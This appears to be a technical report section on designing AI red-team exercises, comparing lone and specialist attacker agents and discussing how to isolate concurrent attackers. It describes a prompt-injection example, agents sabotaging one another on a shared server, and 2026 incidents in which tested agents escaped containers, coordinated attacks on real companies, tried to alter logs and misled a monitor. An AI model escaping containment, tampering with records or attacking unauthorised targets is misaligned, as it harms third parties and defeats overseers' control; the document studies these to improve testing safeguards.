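Now suppose m specialists divide the attempts equally. Each makes n/m attempts and looks for a single type, which it exposes with chance q per attempt. Together they should expect to find

m × [1 − (1 − q)<sup>n/m</sup>]

The two numbers are equal when (1 − q)<sup>1/m</sup> = 1 − p, so the specialists break even at

q = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

When p is small, this is about mp, so a specialist with half the attempts has to be nearly twice as likely to succeed on each one. The budget n cancels out, so making more attempts doesn't change which arrangement is better.

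The table shows the result for two types, p = 10% and ten attempts.

| Attackers | Chance of success per attempt | Expected types found |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist, ten attempts | 10% for each type | 1.30 |
| Two specialists, five attempts each | 30% for its own type | 1.66 |
| Two specialists, five attempts each | 19% for its own type | 1.30 |
| Two specialists, five attempts each | 15% for its own type | 1.11 |

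At 15%, each specialist is half as good again as the generalist at its own type, but the team still finds fewer types.

The required success rate rises with the number of specialists. If p is 5%, two specialists need a success rate of about 10%, five need 23% and ten need 40%. HPTSA's experts succeeded about twice as often per try as a generic agent (18% against 9%), which would be just enough to justify two specialists but not four, which would need 31%. Coordination raises the required rate further. If the orchestrator uses a fifth of the budget in the two-type example, the specialists have eight attempts left and need 23% instead of 19%.

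These figures assume that one attempt can expose several types of failure. This is realistic for a tool like Petri, whose judge scores every conversation on dozens of dimensions, so an auditor looking for deception may also find self-preservation. An orchestrator can give specialists some of this benefit by applying every judge to every transcript. It would then count an address that the shop's agent happened to reveal to the refund attacker.

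### When each attempt tests only one type

Many attempts can expose only one type of failure. A generalist that edits an attachment to get a refund is unlikely to learn anything about leaked addresses. Suppose it picks one type at random for each attempt and exposes it with chance s. The chance that a given attempt exposes any particular type is then s/m, and the specialists break even at

q = 1 − (1 − s/m)<sup>m</sup>

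This is always less than s when there are two or more types, so specialists find more types on average even if they are no more skilled than the generalist. With two types, s = 20% and ten attempts, the specialists find an average of 1.34 types and the generalist finds 1.30.

The specialists do better because they spread the attempts evenly across the types. The advantage is tiny in the two-type example, since ten random choices between two types usually come out fairly even. It's larger with ten types, ten attempts and s = 50%, where ten specialists find 5.0 types on average and the generalist finds 4.0, because its random choices leave an average of about 3.5 types untested. A generalist does worse if it favours one type. If it aims 90% of its attempts at one type in the two-type example, its expected total falls from 1.30 to 1.05.

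But a generalist can also spread its attempts evenly by working through the attack types in order. It then makes the same attempts as equally skilled specialists and should get the same result. A checklist is often enough to achieve this.

### When attempts repeat one another

The formulas above treat attempts as independent, but an attacker often follows a failed attempt with a variation on it. Suppose one approach exposes a failure in 20% of attempts and another never does. A generalist picks one of the two at the start of a run and keeps to it. The table compares several ways of using ten attempts, first for a generalist that picks the working approach half the time, then for one that picks it 10% of the time.

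| Arrangement | Failure found if the generalist picks the working approach 50% of the time | Failure found if it picks it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run of ten attempts | 45% | 9% |
| Two fresh runs of five | 56% | 13% |
| Ten fresh runs of one | 65% | 18% |
| Two specialists, one per approach, five attempts each | 67% | 67% |
| One run that changes approach after five failures | 67% | 67% |

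In the first column, the three arrangements that leave the choice of approach to the generalist all average a 10% chance of success per attempt. Their results differ because a long run commits all its attempts to one choice. Fresh runs reduce the risk of using every attempt on the approach that doesn't work, but they help much less when every copy prefers that approach. Copies of one model could plausibly share such a preference, since 18 of Anthropic's 30 identical agents chose the same name for their branch of the code.

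Assigning a different approach to each specialist avoids getting stuck on one that fails, as long as the list includes one that works. A single attacker can do equally well if it changes approach on schedule. A good generalist might do better by seeing from the target's replies that an approach is hopeless and switching after one attempt instead of five. The case for specialists is therefore strongest when attackers tend to repeat the same approaches and are poor at noticing that they are stuck.

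### Three agents against one in the Go-Explore study

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared one attacker with small teams that had the same total time. The attackers used Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to try something new. The target was an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, with tools for files, commands, email and the web. An attack counted as verified only if hostile text from an untrusted source led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded.

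Each arrangement had 180 seconds. The tuned agent used several additions to the basic algorithm that the simple agents lacked. In one team, the three simple agents had different settings.

| Arrangement | Findings | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned agent, 180 seconds | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| One simple agent, 180 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three simple agents with different settings, 60 seconds each | 16 | 2 | 2 |
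| Three simple agents with the same settings, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are too small and unstable to support Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion that a tuned agent finds more attacks while a team finds more types. Both verified attacks by the team whose members had different settings came from one member, so the variety of settings contributed nothing to them. That member found two types in 60 seconds, but the lone simple agent, apparently with the same settings, found nothing in 180.

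The experiment also used only one random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Elsewhere in the study, five runs with identical settings but different seeds produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. The three matching agents in the last row of the table shared a seed but produced 7, 0 and 0 findings, so fixing the seed didn't make the results repeatable either. The counts are also unreliable because Bhatt and colleagues report that 70–90% of findings were false alarms.

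Another run in the same study contradicts the conclusion about types. In 150 seconds, a single simple agent found six verified attacks of three types, which was more attacks and more types than either team found, in less time. Its target was protected by a filter, so the conditions were not identical, but the result shows that one agent can find several types of attack.

Bhatt and colleagues then increased the number of agents to 100. The number of attack types stopped rising at four by about 20 agents, while the number of attacks kept growing, reaching 54 with 100 agents. Each agent had its own 60 seconds, so 20 agents had 20 minutes of search time in total and 100 agents had 100 minutes. The researchers didn't test one agent for 20 minutes, so it's unclear whether the extra types came from more agents or more time. The researchers also distinguished only four or five types of attack, so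 the curve may have flattened because few were left to find. With the filter on, teams of every size found only one type, although the single agent in the 150-second run had found three under the same filter.

### Anthropic's 45 agents

Anthropic's August 2026 search of open-source software was much larger and used newer models. Its 45 coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and its independent agents with assigned locations found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The two sets had 12 vulnerabilities in common.

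Only about half of the coordinating group's vulnerabilities, roughly 133, were in the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Counting only those, the group found about 5 per million tokens, compared with 3 for the independent agents. The group's rate within the core may have been higher, because it used some of its 27 million tokens on code elsewhere.

The coordinating agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, but they also ran for much longer. The longer run alone probably didn't lower their rate, since they were still finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant pace. The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinating group built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, while the group built on Mythos Preview found 266.

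Neither arm used a single attacker. The independent agents specialised by location, while the coordinating agents began as generalists and specialised as they worked. A single-attacker arm would give one agent 27 million tokens to search the same 15 projects, probably over many sessions because of its limited context. It would also be useful to test 45 isolated copies with the same freedom to choose where to search, to show how much the forum and the reviews contributed.

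The overlap can give a rough idea of how much both arms missed. If all 21 vulnerabilities from the independent agents were in the core, along with 133 from the coordinating group and all 12 shared ones, the capture–recapture estimate is

21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 233

This arithmetic is illustrative, since Anthropic did not publish such an estimate. Together the two arms would have found 21 + 133 − 12 = 142 vulnerabilities in the core, leaving about 90 that neither found. With an overlap of only 12, the total could be anywhere from about 170 to 390 by chance alone.

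The estimate of 233 may also be too low or too high because the method's assumptions may not hold. Both arms used the same model, so they probably tended to find the same easy vulnerabilities, which would make the estimate too low. But the independent agents searched only part of the code, and if the coordinating group concentrated on other parts of the core, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high. Even so, the coordinating group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, more than half, despite choosing its own locations.

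### Equal-compute studies outside red-teaming

Researchers have compared single agents and teams more carefully on other tasks. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. In tests on models from three families, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

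Two of the designs resemble specialist teams. One divides the question into subtasks for parallel workers, and the other gives parallel workers different roles, such as extracting facts or looking for mistakes. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across models and question sets, compared with 34.2% for the subtask workers and 36.5% for the workers with roles. In a single call, Gemini 2.5 showed much less reasoning than requested, so Tran and Kiela added a version of the single agent with instructions to analyse the question at greater length.

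They explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality from information theory. If C is everything a single agent has in its context, Y is the correct answer and M is the messages that a team derives from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. An agent with a very long or cluttered context may overlook things, and a team that divides the material well can then catch up or pull ahead. Cloudflare's engineers had this problem when they asked one agent to search a whole repository.

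The argument applies only partly to red-teaming, because attackers gain new information by querying the target, and each attacker gets replies that the others haven't read. But a single attacker with the same number of queries can gather as much information, so the inequality gives no reason to prefer either arrangement unless context limits or habits affect the result.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of reasoning and coding, including Tran and Kiela's. Some comparisons tested a multi-agent system against both a single answer from one agent and several answers from one agent, combined by a fixed rule such as a vote. The multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the combined answers. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, the multi-agent systems scored an average of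 4.2 percentage points lower than the single agent. Six of the nine studies had set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, so this average can't be taken as typical of the field.

One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Five agents debating scored 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for one agent answering once. A majority vote over the independent answers the five agents gave before debating scored 74.7%, so the debate used more tokens and lowered the score.

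Communication can also make agents' mistakes more alike. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small Llama model, five debating agents all agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate's accuracy was 56.7%, close to the 58.1% estimated for independent answers using the same number of tokens.

Teams do especially badly when each agent has only some of the facts needed for a decision. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each had part of the evidence for a choice among four options. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17% to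 36%, while single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. So if a failure needs two specialties and two attackers each hold half of the evidence for it, they may discuss it and still miss the connection.

These studies are weaker evidence against specialists that work in isolation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a system as multi-agent only if at least one agent can read another's output. By that definition, specialists that work separately and have their findings merged by an ordinary program would be grouped with the single-agent baselines. The audit therefore mainly tests communication, so it is most relevant to teams that use a supervisor or a message board. *SwarmLeak* also tested coordinated attackers, and found that four did no better than one at an equal token budget.

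Red-teaming also has an advantage over question answering because a red team can keep every verified finding, even if only one attacker in ten found it. A group answering a question has to settle on one answer, so a correct minority can lose the vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can help: agents have different information, an outside check can separate good changes from bad ones, or agents built on different models make different mistakes. A red team can meet all three by giving attackers different parts of the target, replaying their findings and mixing models. However, repeated runs of a generalist also benefit from replay and from keeping every verified finding, so they are a harder baseline to beat than a single run.

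## Keeping concurrent attackers isolated

When testers compare attackers, or even just count their findings, they assume that one attacker's attempts don't change another's results. In the shop example, each attacker had its own copy of the agent. If all three had shared one copy, they could have spoiled one another's evidence. Testers must also keep attackers away from anything outside the test. In 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems.

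### How a shared target spoils the evidence

Suppose the injection attacker plants hidden text on a product page, and the refund attacker then mentions that product to the agent. The agent reads the page, obeys the hidden text and issues a refund. The refund attacker's transcript shows only its own message followed by a refund, so the attacker attributes the refund to its wording. When the orchestrator replays the conversation on a fresh copy, the page doesn't contain the hidden text and the agent refuses, so the orchestrator discards a real weakness.

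The agent's memory can cause the same confusion. If one attacker poses as a store manager and the agent saves this as a fact about the customer account, another attacker using that account may get a refund on its first request.

Attackers can also use up capacity that the others need. Suppose the target agent can answer 60 messages a minute and three attackers send 40 each. Half of the 120 messages will get an error. If the judge counts errors as safe replies, an attack that works 10% of the time will appear to work 5% of the time. Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

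Interference builds up quickly. If each attempt has a chance c of leaving a lasting change in the target, the chance that n attempts by other attackers have changed nothing is (1 − c)<sup>n</sup>. With c = 1% and 200 attempts by the other two attackers, the chance that the target is unchanged is only 13%. A lone attacker changes its target too, but its transcript contains everything it did, while in a team the cause of a failure may be in another attacker's transcript.

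Finding the cause takes extra replays. If 16 lasting changes came before a failure, the orchestrator can replay the attack with half of them in place and see whether the failure returns. It can find a single cause in four steps by halving the remaining candidates each time. But if the failure appears in only 30% of replays, each step needs about ten replays, or up to 40 in total. The search doesn't work if the failure requires two changes that end up in different halves.

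### Copies, resets, logs and replay

Testers have several ways to prevent or untangle interference, and each can hide some failures.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the target for each attacker | Stops one attacker's changes from reaching another | Failures that need several users at once |
| A reset after each attempt | Stops earlier attempts from affecting later ones | Failures that build up over several conversations |
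| A log of every change to the target | Shows who changed what, and in which order | Changes in parts of the system that the log doesn't cover |
| Replay of the recorded actions | Tests whether a suspected cause is the real one | Failures that depend on exact timing |

Separate copies are the simplest remedy, but they rule out failures that appear only under simultaneous use. For example, two conversations might request a refund on the same $60 order at almost the same moment:

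| Step | First conversation | Second conversation | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent checks the order and finds no refund | | 0 |
| 2 | | Agent checks the order and finds no refund | 0 |
| 3 | Agent pays $60 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Agent pays $60 | 2 |

The shop can pay twice even when each conversation follows the rules, because a second request can arrive between the check and the payment. An attacker that has its own copy of the shop and waits for every reply will never trigger this failure. Replay may also miss it unless the log records request times precisely enough to repeat them. If the gap between the check and the payment lasts 0.2 seconds, and the second request arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, each replay has a 2% chance of reproducing the failure. Even 50 replays would miss it more than a third of the time.

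An agent with a memory may store a harmful instruction in one conversation and act on it in the next. Resetting the target between the two erases the instruction, so testers miss this kind of failure. AutoRedClaw avoids this by starting some of its tests with the instruction already in place. Testers can also reset the target after a whole series of conversations instead of after each one.

A reasonable compromise is to give most attackers their own copies of the target and keep one shared copy for attacks that need several users. The orchestrator should number all attackers' actions on the shared copy in a single sequence. It can then replay a finding with everyone's actions, and again with only one attacker's.

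### Three agents on one server

Agents that share a machine may also interfere on purpose. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic observed the agents for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them deliberately, and responded with sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict never settled, and dozens of runs were still unresolved after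 four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but in some runs with it and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

This evidence applies only partly to attackers with different objectives. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent could succeed only if the other two failed, whereas the shop's attackers can both succeed, since its agent can leak an address and also issue a wrongful refund. The agents in the experiment also had enough control of the server to lock one another out, while the shop's refund attacker can only send messages. The risk of conflict is greater in a penetration test, where one attacker might try to crash a machine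 that another has just broken into. Telling attackers about one another from the start might prevent some conflicts, since the agents in the experiment had to work out why their changes kept disappearing.

Concurrent attackers can spoil a test even when they settle their conflicts peacefully. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between their languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. An attacker that did the same would leave its cell untested. Agents that made peace also often removed their harmful code, which would destroy evidence in a red-team exercise unless a separate log had recorded it.

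### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate containers, which were supposed to keep them apart and off the internet. But the containers shared a service for installing software, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

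METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

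Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

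Communication let the agents do things none could have done alone. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Their results were therefore no longer independent measurements of what each agent could do.

The agents also tried to alter the record of their actions. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although the changes it saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Resets had also erased some recent transcript history. A red team should therefore store its log where neither the attackers nor a reset can change it.

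OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the shared service, but they advised letting the run continue. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, removed the access the agents had gained and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

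Clearing the service again might not have been enough. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. A reset has to cover everywhere attackers can write, including storage outside the target. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

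OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym, removed the shared service from that research environment and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It is moving risky work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. It now also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

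OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different one. The June alert also shows that detection is useful only if somebody then stops the run.

OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. Stopping matters in red-teaming because a divided search will often assign an attacker to a cell where the target has no weakness, and that attacker needs to be able to report that it found nothing.

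### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real company.

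In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Each run involved one Claude agent working alone, so these breaches are evidence about containment, not about communication between attackers.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It later withdrew this claim after finding that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted good evidence that they were on the real internet.

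Replay helped correct the first account. One model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic had cited this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on attacking. Another model was much less likely to proceed when clues were added that the attack was unauthorised. Replays like these can test explanations drawn from a single transcript.

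Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its security tests and moved its riskiest internal ones into stronger sandboxes. It also added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now run tests without internet access by default and check the set-up before each one. They must also state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.

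Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable. A red team looking for unknown failures can't do this, because nobody knows beforehand whether the target will fail.

### What more attackers add

Each additional run gives an attacker another chance to escape. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that average rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one breach, and a test with 100,000 runs about a 99% chance. The real risk depends on the set-up, since four of the six breaches came from a single test.

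If attackers can message each other, one escape can lead to many. Suppose each of 1,200 attackers has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. An average of 1.2 will get out if they can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed may show all the others how.

Messages can also weaken an attacker's restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it recognised it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

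Before a run, testers can check for paths between containers by writing a harmless marker from one container everywhere it has write access, then trying to read the marker from another. Testing one container at a time won't reveal these paths. The check needs to cover package services, caches and anything else that both containers use.

Many attackers also produce more activity than one person can follow. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of nearly five a minute. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person 73 eight-hour days. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic's first automated search also missed the runs that contained its fourth incident.

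Automated monitors can be misled too. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably in Anthropic's tests.

Even a prompt human response can be too slow, because at the message board's average rate, attackers could post about 280 more messages in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking an alert. Ending only the run that caused the alert may not help, because other attackers may already have read what it posted. An orchestrator can instead pause every attacker as soon as a serious alert arrives and let a person decide whether to resume.
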